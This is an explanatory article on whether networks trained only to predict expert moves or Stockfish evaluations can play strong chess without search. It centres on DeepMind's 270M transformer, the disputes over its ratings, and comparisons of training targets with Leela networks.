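# Strong play from models trained only to predict expert moves and evaluations

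## The claim that predicting well is enough to play well

A chess program normally chooses its move by search. It works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those, and plays the move whose consequences look best. Researchers have also built strong chess players by training a neural network (a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers) to predict experts' moves or their evaluations of positions, then having it play the move its predictions rank highest. Some of these networks learn from games between people, others from a chess program's evaluations. One reached a rating of 2895 against human opponents online, which is grandmaster level, without examining any sequence of future moves.

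Such results bear on an older dispute about whether a model that predicts intelligent behaviour well enough thereby gains the ability that produces it. The same question arises for language models, which are first trained to predict the next word in human text. Chess is an unusually clean test case because researchers can measure separately how well a network predicts and how well it plays.

### Spectators and players

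Sceptics argue that predicting data and choosing actions to reach a goal are different abilities. A meteorologist could forecast every storm perfectly without having a plan for steering a ship around one. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of proposed ways to measure machine intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007) recorded the worry that a powerful data compressor might not turn easily into a general AI. They also faulted sequence prediction tests because the test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next, whereas success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

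Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from the rewards their actions bring), argued the point more forcefully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton said that language models mimic people, and that mimicry is "not about figuring out what to do". When Patel proposed that predicting the next word is itself a goal, Sutton answered that it cannot be one, because a predictor has no influence on which words come next. Sutton also distinguished predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen. The same distinction applies to chess. A network trained only to predict which move an expert chose does not learn whether the move won. A network trained to estimate winning chances does learn from forecasts of the result, but someone else made those forecasts.

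The standard reply starts from the fact that in chess the data are choices. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a perfect predictor of a planner's moves must somehow arrive at whatever the planner's computation arrives at. But this argument depends on predicting moves, and predicting the result requires much less. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of an observer who knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it, and who can therefore forecast his win without knowing how he will do it.

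Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the general argument in reply to Patel in March 2023, saying that predicting the next word well enough means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, added that prediction can be harder than the activity predicted. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a reader who wants to predict the factors from the product has to factorise it. People also spend hours on text that a model must predict quickly. The same mismatch arises in chess when a player thinks for ten minutes about a move that a network has to guess in a fraction of a second.

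One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that you can't tell much about what a particular system will achieve from what its training objective rewards in the limit. That seems right. A perfect predictor of Deep Blue would play like Deep Blue, but nobody has a perfect predictor, so the argument needs measurements of how well imperfect ones play.

### A rook ending

A small position introduces the terms. Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on d5, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and nothing defends the black pawn on d5. If White's rook takes it, Black's rook moves to e1 and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns shut the king in. The pawn move h3 avoids the checkmate by giving the king an escape square on h2.

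White has 17 legal moves here. A program that tried each of them, and then each Black reply, would find the checkmate at the second step. Examining moves and replies in this way is called *search*. The work grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side make some 810,000 sequences. An *engine* such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero therefore combines search with an evaluator, which judges the positions where the search stops. Leela and the DeepMind program it was modeled on, AlphaZero, use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which visits promising-looking moves more often.

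The evaluator estimates the chance of winning, called a *value*. A *state-value* is the value of a position, and an *action-value* is the value of making a particular move in a position. If an engine judged White to be one pawn's worth behind after h3, the conversion used on the chess site Lichess would give h3 an action-value of about 41 percent. Taking the pawn has an action-value of zero.

A *policy* gives each legal move a probability. Suppose that half of all club players in this position would choose h3, a quarter would step sideways with the king to f1 (also safe), and a quarter would grab the pawn. A network that had learned this perfectly would output 50, 25 and 25 percent. A program can play from such a policy by drawing a move at random in those proportions, and then it walks into checkmate one time in four. It can also sharpen the proportions first. With a *temperature* of T,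 the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

| Temperature | h3 | King to f1 | Rook takes pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 6% | 6% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network has learned nothing new between the top row and the bottom one, yet the blunder has gone.

These networks produce their outputs in a *forward pass*, a single run from input to output with a fixed amount of computation. A player is *searchless* if it picks its move from such outputs without building a tree of continuations. Some searchless players still run the network once for every legal move.

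Players of this kind differ mainly in where their examples come from. In *behavioural cloning*, the network learns to predict the move an expert chose. In *distillation*, it learns to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger system, called the *oracle*. The two overlap when the expert is an engine. AlphaZero and Leela learned from *self-play*. Each program played against itself and trained its network on the games, so the network learned from planning done by the program's own search.

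Researchers usually measure playing strength by *Elo rating*, which is calculated from game results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 percent. Ratings depend on the pool of players, so those from different pools are not directly comparable. Researchers also report *puzzle accuracy*, the share of tactical puzzles in which a program finds the whole winning sequence, and, for models of human play, *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's top move matches the human's.

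### Prediction measured in bits

People often frame the dispute in terms of compression because prediction and compression are two forms of the same task. If a predictor gives a move probability p before the player makes it, a suitable code can record the move in log2(1/p) bits. A move with probability one half takes one bit, a move with probability one quarter takes two, and a move with probability one takes none. Arithmetic coding gets very close to these lengths over a whole file. The usual training objective for move prediction, the *log loss*, is the same quantity up to the base of the logarithm, so lowering a network's log loss also shortens the record of the games.

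Hutter built a competition on this equivalence, with a nominal fund of 500,000 euros for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* argues that better compression provably means better prediction, and that predicting the environment well "is key for being able to act well". It adds that decision theory turns a predictive model into good actions. Hutter's position is thus weaker than the slogan that compression is intelligence, because it requires planning as well as prediction.

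There is evidence that models that predict better also tend to perform better. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which the compression rates of language models tracked their scores on other tasks almost linearly. But a correlation across models leaves room for large exceptions, and the rook ending contains one. The faithful network, with its 50, 25 and 25 percent, needs an average of 1.5 bits to record a club player's move. A rival network that gives h3 90 percent and the other two moves 5 percent each needs about 2.24 bits, so it is the worse predictor. If both draw moves from their own probabilities, however, the rival blunders one time in twenty and the faithful network one time in four, because the best compressor of data that contain mistakes has to assign probability to those mistakes.

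A model can also compress data without understanding what the data describes. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) contrasts Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same observations in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler learns anything about planets. The paper concludes that compression accompanies understanding but is not the same thing. A chess compressor could likewise save many bits by storing popular openings and still be unable to play well by move fifteen.

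Hutter's contest counts the size of the program along with the size of the compressed file, to keep entrants from simply storing the text in the program. Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* accepts the theory but objects that this rule excludes the large networks that have driven progress in AI. It proposes testing models on text written after they are frozen. Chess researchers can easily do something similar by testing on games played after those in the training set.

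### Three claims inside the reply

"A good enough predictor can plan" can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest claim, *copying*, is that a predictor can reproduce a planner's play. *Inner planning* is the claim that it does this by working out future moves inside the network. *Surpassing* is the claim that a predictor can play better than the players it learned from. Inner planning and surpassing do not imply each other, and evidence for copying does not show whether either is true.

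The claim that copying is enough to play well can be tested by measuring playing strength. It gains support if a searchless network plays close to the level of its source in positions absent from its training data, and more so if the gap shrinks as the network grows. It loses support if the network's strength disappears in unfamiliar positions, or if the gap persists at every scale. Even a network that agreed with its source on 95 percent of moves, independently each time, would match it throughout a 40-move game only about 13 percent of the time. Most departures do no harm, since a position often has several good moves, but one can be enough to lose. A commenter on the Arbital page raised the opposite worry, that a person could "predict" Deep Blue by carrying out its calculations on paper, which amounts to running Deep Blue slowly. The claim becomes interesting when the predictor has far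 less computation available than the planner had.

Inner planning is much harder to establish, because good moves alone cannot show it. Legg and Hutter recount the philosophers' objection that a machine with an impossibly large table of answers could pass a test of intelligence without having any. No table covers chess, but a network could also use learned patterns in place of calculation. A network might play h3 instead of taking the pawn on d5 because it represents the rook landing on e1, or because it has learned that rooks should not leave the back row while the king is boxed in. One way to distinguish these explanations is to look inside the network for signals that correspond to later moves, and check whether disrupting them spoils its choice. Another is to test it on positions where the familiar pattern points to the wrong move and only calculation finds the right one. Failure on such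 positions would count against inner planning, as would strong play that did not change when the supposed signals were disrupted. The training task does not settle whether a network plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling an AI a mere predictor confuses levels, since on some level people are also predictors, of their next sensation.

Sutskever argued that a network that has understood why people act as they do could surpass them by extrapolating to a person wiser than any in the data. Yudkowsky noted that an actress who can foresee someone's errors need not be prone to them. Averaging is a less exotic way to surpass the people in the data. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, recalls a 1906 fair where people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton analysed 787 of the guesses and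 found a median of 1,207 pounds, while the ox weighed 1,198. If individual errors are mostly noise, a model of the crowd can beat its members. A commenter replied that errors may instead be mostly shared bias, which averaging doesn't remove. In the rook ending, averaging works because most club players avoid the blunder of taking the pawn, but if most of them took it, the same procedure would choose that move every time.

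An imitator surpasses its sources if it earns a higher rating than every player whose games it learned from, measured in the same pool. Imitators at low temperature have sometimes done this. A ceiling at the level of the source would count against the claim, and researchers expect one when a network is distilled from a strong engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), who trained the network rated 2895, think their method is unlikely to do significantly better than the engine it learned from. Even a clear success would leave open how the imitator did it, because it could surpass the players just by avoiding their blunders, without making any plan they could not have made.

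### Why chess is a good test

Chess performance can be measured without human judgment. Each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a rating can be calculated from thousands of results. Engines much stronger than any human can grade individual moves. Essays and business plans have no such measures, so people may mistake a fluent imitation of expertise for actual expertise for a long time.

Chess also makes memorisation a poor strategy, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred. Ruoss and colleagues drew their training positions from 10 million games and their test positions from 1,000 games played the following month. Only 14.7 percent of the test positions had appeared in training, and those were mostly from the first few moves. For their puzzles, the share was 1.33 percent. Queloz and Beckmann observe that when a system succeeds in routine conditions but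 fails erratically once they vary, people take this as a sign that it lacks understanding. Conditions vary in every chess game, though only within fixed rules and among positions that players tend to reach.

The claim here is about planning, which is narrower than general intelligence, and Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes general intelligence from high skill in one game. For decades, planning in chess meant search. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* starts with papers by Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and others in the 1950s. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers 1,000 dollars that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, on hardware that examined some 200 million moves per second. Given that history, a grandmaster-level player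 that does no search is surprising, even though Stockfish had run a search to produce each label in the training data.

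## A transformer trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind AlphaZero, developed the network rated 2895. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with the answers attached, could produce strong play in a game that seems to demand search. They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and took the answers from Stockfish 16. Later that year Ruoss and colleagues published a revised version as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here Stockfish did a huge amount of searching once, during data preparation, and the network draws on the results in every game it plays.

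### Fifteen billion labels

The researchers downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, most of them played by people of widely varying strength. They extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They then gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the winning chances after each legal move in each position. With about 29 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values. Running the searches one after another would have taken almost 24 years. The researchers released the dataset publicly as ChessBench.

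The human games supplied only a selection of positions that tend to arise in practice, and the moves people chose don't affect these labels. If a beginner left a queen undefended, Stockfish scored that blunder along with all the alternatives, so the position became as useful as one from a master's game. All the planning in the data comes from Stockfish, but very little of it reaches the network, because each search is recorded as one number, without the lines of play that led to it.

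Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted them to winning chances with the formula that Lichess uses:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An equal position gives 50 percent. For a lead of one pawn (+100), the exponential is about 0.692, and 100/1.692 is 59 percent. For a lead of three pawns (+300), it is about 0.331, which gives 75 percent. Each extra pawn adds less as the lead grows. The first adds 9 percentage points, and the tenth adds only one. Training on these percentages therefore rewards a network much more for judging close positions accurately than for measuring the size of a large advantage.

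The researchers then divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal *bins*, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. Near equality, a bin covers less than a tenth of a pawn. The top bin covers every lead of more than about 13 pawns and every forced checkmate, however many moves it takes. The network gives each bin a probability, as a language model does for each possible next word, instead of producing a single estimate.

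The first version of the work trained the network with the log loss on the correct bin. This loss ignores how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. If the right answer is 59 percent, a network that puts all its confidence on 60 percent is penalized as much as one that puts it all on 5 percent. The published version used a method called HL-Gauss, which spreads each label over the neighbouring bins in a narrow bell curve. If the curve puts a share q of the label in a bin and the network gives that bin probability p, the loss is the sum of −q log p over all the bins, so a near miss is penalized less than a large error.

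Small-scale tests for the first version suggest that the network's strength did not come from such details. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of bins from 16 to 256, and puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.0 and 84.4 percent. A network that predicted a single number solved slightly more puzzles than one that predicted bins (82.6 against 81.3 percent), but it matched Stockfish's preferred move less often (58.9 against 62.3 percent).

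### Choosing a move

The network receives a position as a string of 77 characters. Sixty-four of them give the contents of the squares, and the rest record whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and a few other details. One more symbol stands for the move to be evaluated. The input does not include earlier positions. The largest network, the 270M model, has 270 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, arranged in 16 layers. The 136M and 9M models have 136 million and 9 million parameters, with eight layers each.

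To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, which means 17 runs in the rook ending described earlier. For each move, it multiplies the value of each bin by the probability the network gave that bin and adds the results to get an expected value, then plays the move with the highest one. Suppose that for capturing the pawn on d5, which allows checkmate, the network gives an 80 percent probability to the lowest bin and 20 percent to a bin worth about 60 percent. The capture's expected value is about 12 percent. If h3 has the highest expected value, at 41 percent, the program plays h3, even though the network gave some probability to the capture not losing.

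The program never examines Black's reply. The checkmate on e1 comes one move after the capture, so the network must judge the capture from the position before it is played. The researchers also trained networks to predict a position's value or Stockfish's top move, but the main results come from predicting action-values. They concede that evaluating the position after every legal move could count as a one-step search, because the program must work out what each move leads to, and they restrict the phrase "without search" to players that don't need to do this. The distinction is a fine one, since the action-value player also considers every legal move, and neither kind of player examines the opponent's reply.

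Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, timed the largest network at 23 milliseconds per move on a modern AI chip. Stockfish, at 50 milliseconds for each legal move, needed about 1.4 seconds for a typical position. These times don't show how much computation the network saves, because the hardware is very different. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, estimated that the network performs about 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, assuming 20 legal moves. That may well be more than Stockfish performs in 1.4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

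So the network's disadvantage probably lies in how its arithmetic is organised, rather than in how much it does. Stockfish can follow a promising capture many moves deep and abandon a bad one almost at once, because each result affects what it calculates next. The network puts every position through the same 16 layers in the same order. To reproduce Stockfish's conclusions, it has to use a much shorter chain of steps.

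### Playing strength

Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength in a tournament between programs, in online games on Lichess, and on 10,000 puzzles. The oracle in the last row is Stockfish run under the same conditions that produced the labels.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Lichess blitz Elo against humans | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
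| 136M network | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
| 270M network | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish oracle | 2711 | 2713 | – | – |

(The first version gave slightly lower figures for the networks: 2007 and 2224 for the two smaller ones in the tournament, and puzzle accuracies of 85.5, 92.1 and 93.5 percent.)

The largest network has the same rating in two columns because the researchers set the tournament scale to match its Lichess rating against bots, so the tournament measures only the differences between players. The largest network finished 412 points behind the oracle, which corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(412/400)), or about 8.5 percent. Over 100 games it might draw 17 and lose 83. The gap in Lichess ratings against bots was almost the same, 414 points, though Stockfish played only 30 games there.

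By that measure the network is a poor substitute for Stockfish, but it is still a strong player. In the tournament for the first version, AlphaZero's value network, playing without its usual search, reached a rating of only 1853.

The puzzle results are more surprising because a puzzle usually has only one winning sequence, and the network found it in more than nine puzzles out of ten. In positions from ordinary games, the 270M network of the first version agreed with Stockfish's top choice only 69.4 percent of the time. It was even worse at ranking all the moves. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.30 with Stockfish's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the network put about 65 percent of pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish. Most of these disagreements must be harmless, or the network could not play as well as it does. Ordinary positions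 often contain several moves of nearly equal value, and a player can choose a good move without ranking the terrible ones correctly.

As the networks grow from 9M to 136M and then 270M parameters, the gap to the oracle shrinks from 686 points to 452 and then 412, and the expected score against Stockfish rises from about 2 percent to 7 and then 8.5. This is the pattern to expect if a predictor can approach the planner it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues think a large enough network with enough data would eventually close the gap, though they say their results don't establish this. The first increase in size added about 60 points per doubling, and the second added about 40. If each further doubling added 40 to 60 points, matching the oracle would take roughly 30 to 340 billion parameters, but three networks are far too few to show that the gains would continue.

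Two other groups have tested the released networks. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament with 200 games between each pair of players, and again fixed the largest network's rating at 2299. Badanin played each network 1,000 times against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. Badanin's scale is specific to that engine, so only the differences within each column are comparable.

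| Network | Ruoss and colleagues | Monroe and colleagues | Badanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 2025 | 2044 | 2403 |
| 136M | 2259 | 2257 | 2584 |
| 270M | 2299 | 2299 | 2505 |

The two tournaments agree closely. Monroe and colleagues also found similar puzzle accuracies, of 86.2, 92.7 and 94.2 percent. Badanin's test, however, puts the 136M network 79 points above the 270M network. Against such a weak opponent, that gap comes from a small difference in scores, about 96.6 percent against 94.8. A few extra failures to finish off won games could produce it. Still, the results don't firmly establish that the largest network is stronger than the middle one. The improvement from 9M to 136M is much larger and appears in all three columns.

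In the first version, the researchers also described the 270M network as, to their knowledge, the strongest chess engine without explicit search. The Leela project disputed this within the month. Lc0 (2024) found that its latest networks were significantly more accurate on hard Lichess puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800. More recently, Monroe and colleagues trained a network on Leela's self-play games. It reached a rating of 2374 in their tournament with a single forward pass per move, and they estimated that it used less than a fiftieth of the computation of the 270M network. So the 412-point gap reflects one network design and one set of labels, and is weak evidence about the limits of searchless play in general.

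### The memorisation objection

The largest network is too small to store the 15 billion evaluations it was trained on. With 128 bins, each label takes seven bits, so the labels alone would fill about 13 gigabytes, while the network's parameters take up about one gigabyte at four bytes each. The labels could be compressed somewhat, since most legal moves are bad and many labels therefore fall in the low bins, but a lookup table would also have to identify the position that each label belongs to.

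The small overlap between training and test data also suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the networks' accuracy. Of the puzzle positions, 1.33 percent occur in the training data. If the largest network had solved all of these from memory, it would still have solved 95.3 percent of the others. Of the game positions, 14.7 percent overlap. If the network from the first version had matched Stockfish from memory in all of these, it would still have picked Stockfish's move in about 64 percent of the new ones.

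These figures count only exact repeats, though. A new position may differ from a training position by only one pawn at the edge of the board, and the old answer will often still be right. So a network could do well by reusing answers from similar positions, which is more than memorisation but much less than planning.

In smaller experiments, Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 7 million or more parameters started to *overfit* when trained on only 10,000 games. The networks kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions, which is a sign of memorisation. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games, and none of the three main networks overfitted on the full 10 million.

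The dataset normally includes each position once, however many games passed through it. In another experiment, the researchers restored the natural frequencies, so that popular openings appeared many times, and puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Variety evidently matters far more than repeated training on common positions. This is good evidence against rote learning, but it can't rule out that the network carries over answers from similar positions, because a more varied training set also provides more positions to carry them over from.

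The effect of depth is harder to explain as retrieval. The researchers compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network solved 62.3 percent of the puzzles with two layers, 76.2 percent with four and 81.3 percent with eight. Sixteen layers brought no further gain. All these networks had about the same capacity for storing answers, so the deeper ones presumably did better because they could perform more steps in succession, though the comparison doesn't show what those steps compute.

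The 9M network's rating against bots fell from 2054 in normal chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. Literal memorisation can't explain the results in normal chess, but the network's skill does depend on positions resembling those it was trained on.

### Is it grandmaster-level?

The title of the first version called the network's chess "grandmaster-level", based on its rating of 2895 against humans. Against bots, the same network was rated 2299. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to score about 97 percent against one rated 596 points lower.

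Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, people tend to resign when losing badly, while many bots play on, and the network is sometimes clumsy at finishing won games (the researchers had Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions). Second, people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Third, bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

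The researchers do not say how much each explanation contributes, but the ratings they report must have drifted. The Stockfish oracle is rated 2713 in the bot pool, 182 points below the network's rating of 2895 among humans. If those two ratings were on the same scale, the network would score about 74 percent against Stockfish, but its measured strength implies 8.5 percent. The network's ratings of 2895 among humans and 2299 among bots are therefore not directly comparable.

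The third explanation also has support. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games for the researchers found that it usually lost to bots because of a single tactical blunder. In one loss, its bishop took a pawn on h3 and the reply g4 won the bishop. The masters described its style as aggressive and optimistic, with frequent sacrifices that set opponents difficult problems even when they were unsound. This style works well against a person with little time but badly against a program that calculates the refutation. In another game, which the network still won, it strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight and evaluated the position as better for Black, its own side. One move later, its evaluation had reversed to match Stockfish's. A player that looked even slightly further ahead could have discovered the mistake before making it.

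The number of games is also small. The rating against humans rests on 174 games and the one against bots on 228. A few hundred games can give a reasonable estimate when the opponents are of similar strength, but they tell us much less when one side wins nearly everything. Suppose the human opponents had an average rating of 2100. Over 174 games, a player rated 2895 would be expected to score about 172 points and a player rated 2700 about 169. A handful of unusual results would then separate an exceptional grandmaster from an ordinary one on the Lichess scale. (The 2100 is only an illustration. The researchers mention one opponent with a blitz rating of 2145.)

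*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a 2024 forum post, argues that those opponents may be unlike other Lichess players, because Lichess does not pair bots with people automatically and a person has to seek out a bot and challenge it. The grandmaster title also requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. According to the post, Lichess ratings run perhaps 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, so 2895 would still be enough, but the difference may be larger for top players. Magnus Carlsen's highest Lichess rating is 500 points above his highest FIDE rating, and subtracting 500 from 2895 gives 2395, which falls short of 2500.

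One of the network's developers replied in the comments that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against people of all levels. The post's writer accepted this and added a correction at the top. Ignoring draws, a bot only as strong as the grandmaster would win all six games about once in 64 matches, so the 6–0 result is some evidence that the bot was stronger. The developer also said that many of the supposedly weak opponents were strong players using secondary accounts, which would make the bot's record more impressive than their ratings suggest. But the games were unpublished, and the developer admitted that a statistically meaningful test would need many more. Another commenter, who often plays on Lichess, said that most grandmasters there have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800.

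Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for this family of searchless networks, including their own, because they think "grandmaster" overstates the evidence. They note that measured strength depends on the pool of opponents, that online ratings are much higher than in-person ratings, and that the evidence against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz. The one exception they know of is an exhibition reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100. That result is weak evidence for "grandmaster-level", because a player rated 2300 would win five in a row against a player rated 2100 about one time in four, again ignoring draws.

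Nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours instead of minutes, and Miłosz and colleagues argue that such games are needed to settle whether the network plays at grandmaster level. This is their most important objection, because blitz favours a player that doesn't search. Given two hours, a grandmaster can calculate long variations and check for blunders, while the network still takes 23 milliseconds and plays the same move. Its results support calling it grandmaster-level in online blitz against people, and Ruoss and colleagues say they have not calibrated it under official tournament conditions.

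## How much depends on what is predicted and on the search behind it

The 270M network learned to predict action-values, but Stockfish's searches can also provide other labels, such as the value of the position or the best move. An engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search can provide a fourth, the number of times its search visited each move. The choice of label changes a network's playing strength by hundreds of points.

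### Four targets and their playing rules

| Target | What the network predicts | Move the program plays | Network runs per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | The chance that each move is the oracle's choice | The most probable one | One |
| Visit counts | The share of the search's visits that each move received | The one with the largest share | One |
| Action-value | The value of making a given move | The one with the highest expected value | One per legal move |
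| State-value | The value of a position for the side to move | The one that leaves the opponent worst off | One per legal move |

The state-value player needs the rules of chess to produce the positions it evaluates. In the rook ending, it tries each of White's 17 legal moves on an internal board and has the network estimate Black's chances in the resulting position. If White takes the pawn on d5, Black can checkmate immediately, so a good network puts Black's chances near 100 percent and the program rejects the capture.

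Ruoss and colleagues compared three of the targets using the design of their 9M network. One million games gave them 1.6 billion action-values but only about 55 million state-values or best moves, because a position has one of each. They therefore ran the comparison twice, the second time with 40 million examples of every kind. These are the resulting Elo ratings, with the best-move player set to zero:

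| Target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0 | 0 |
| State-value | +257 | +264 |
| Action-value | +492 | +252 |

The advantage of action-values over state-values disappears when the amount of data is equal, so the advantage came from having about 29 times as many examples. The best-move player is still about 250 points weaker than the state-value player and would score about 18 percent against it.

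### What a best-move label leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues think that a network learns less from best-move labels because they discard everything the search found except one move. Suppose Stockfish gives h3 a value of 41 percent in the rook ending, the king move to f1 a value of 40 percent, and the capture zero. The best-move label is just "h3", so a network that prefers the king move gets the same penalty as one that prefers the capture, even though the king move is almost as good as h3 and the capture loses the game. When several moves tied for best, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so some labels were partly random.

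The number of bits in a label can't explain the gap, however. These experiments sorted values into 32 bins, so a state-value label holds at most 5 bits, about the same as a choice among 30 moves, which holds at most 4.9. The best-move labels also took more search, because Stockfish evaluated every legal move for 50 milliseconds to find the best one, but ran only one 50-millisecond search for a state-value. Yet the best-move labels produced the weakest player, which suggests that the amount of search matters less than how much of Stockfish's evaluation the labels give the network.

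Some of the gap probably arises during play, because the value-based players run the network about 30 times per move and the best-move player runs it once. For networks that predict both moves and values, choosing moves by value has added between 38 and 233 points in published tests. The difference in labels may therefore account for well under 250 points.

### Learning from visit counts

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the oracle's whole distribution over moves would largely close the gap, though they did not test this. Leela's developers already train their networks in a similar way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that they train one output to predict the share of search visits each move received, and another to predict the result of the game. Both players search throughout that game, so Leela's values predict results for players who will keep searching.

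A search in the style of AlphaZero spreads its visits according to a formula. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a standard version, in which each visit goes to the move with the highest score:

score = Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found for the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability the network's policy assigns to the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to the position. The second term makes the search try promising moves early and shrinks as it explores them.

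In a version of the rook ending with only three candidate moves, the policy starts with the club players' proportions of 50 percent for h3, 25 for the king move and 25 for the capture. Suppose h3 and the king move both turn out to be worth −0.18, which corresponds to 41 percent. The capture looks good on its first visit, which returns 0.2, but every later visit finds the checkmate and returns −1. After 100 visits, about 63 have gone to h3, 32 to the king move and 5 to the capture. A network trained on these shares learns to give the capture 5 percent instead of 25, without being shown the checkmate.

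Visit counts also penalise mistakes more sensibly. Two networks might both give h3 60 percent, while one gives the king move 35 percent and the capture 5, and the other reverses those figures. With "h3" as the label, both have a log loss of 0.74 bits. With the visit shares as the label, the first, safer network has a loss of 1.17 bits and the second has a loss of 1.92.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured how the choice of training target affects play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They trained one network on the moves that a tree search chose in 100,000 positions and another on the search's visit counts. The first predicted the search's choice slightly better, with an error rate of 47.0 percent against 47.7. But the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, plus or minus 13,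 presumably because fewer of its errors came in positions where they mattered.

Visit counts are still labels suited to a player that can search. Miłosz and colleagues call them a noisy proxy for the move that gives a searchless player the best chance of winning. A search might favour a sacrifice because it has found the one continuation that justifies it, but a network that copies the sacrifice must later find that continuation without searching. The mismatch may be small, since fine-tuning a Leela network on games it played without search gained only about 17 points.

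### Whether evaluating every move counts as search

Miłosz and colleagues call the DeepMind network's method of play a "one-ply value lookup", a *ply* being one move by one side. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, say that a value-based player is "emulating a search of depth 1". This description fits the state-value player best, because it actually generates the next positions.

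With the same amount of data, the state-value player finished only 12 points ahead of the action-value player, which is within the margin of error. The gap should have been larger if generating the next positions were a large advantage. So there is little evidence that lacking this small amount of explicit lookahead helps or hurts the action-value player.

Comparing the values of all legal moves can take as long as a real search. In timings by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela took about 4 milliseconds to choose a move using its policy and 117 using its values. A search with 400 *simulations*, each following one line of play down the tree and evaluating the position at its end, took 116 milliseconds. The value-based player was slow partly because the researchers ran its evaluations one after another, so these times are a poor guide to the amount of computation. But value-based players clearly don't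 save much effort during play in this setup. A policy player that uses a single forward pass is the cleaner test of play without search.

### A student of Leela's search

The network that reached 2374 in a single pass, which Monroe and colleagues call Leela-CF, is such a player. It has 191 million parameters and treats the board as 64 squares, with connections between squares that adapt to the position. When it chooses moves by value instead of policy, its rating rises to 2466. That is 167 points above the DeepMind network's 2299 in the same tournament, enough for an expected score of about 72 percent. The policy player's lead is only 75 points, and it is less certain because each rating has a margin of error of about 36 points.

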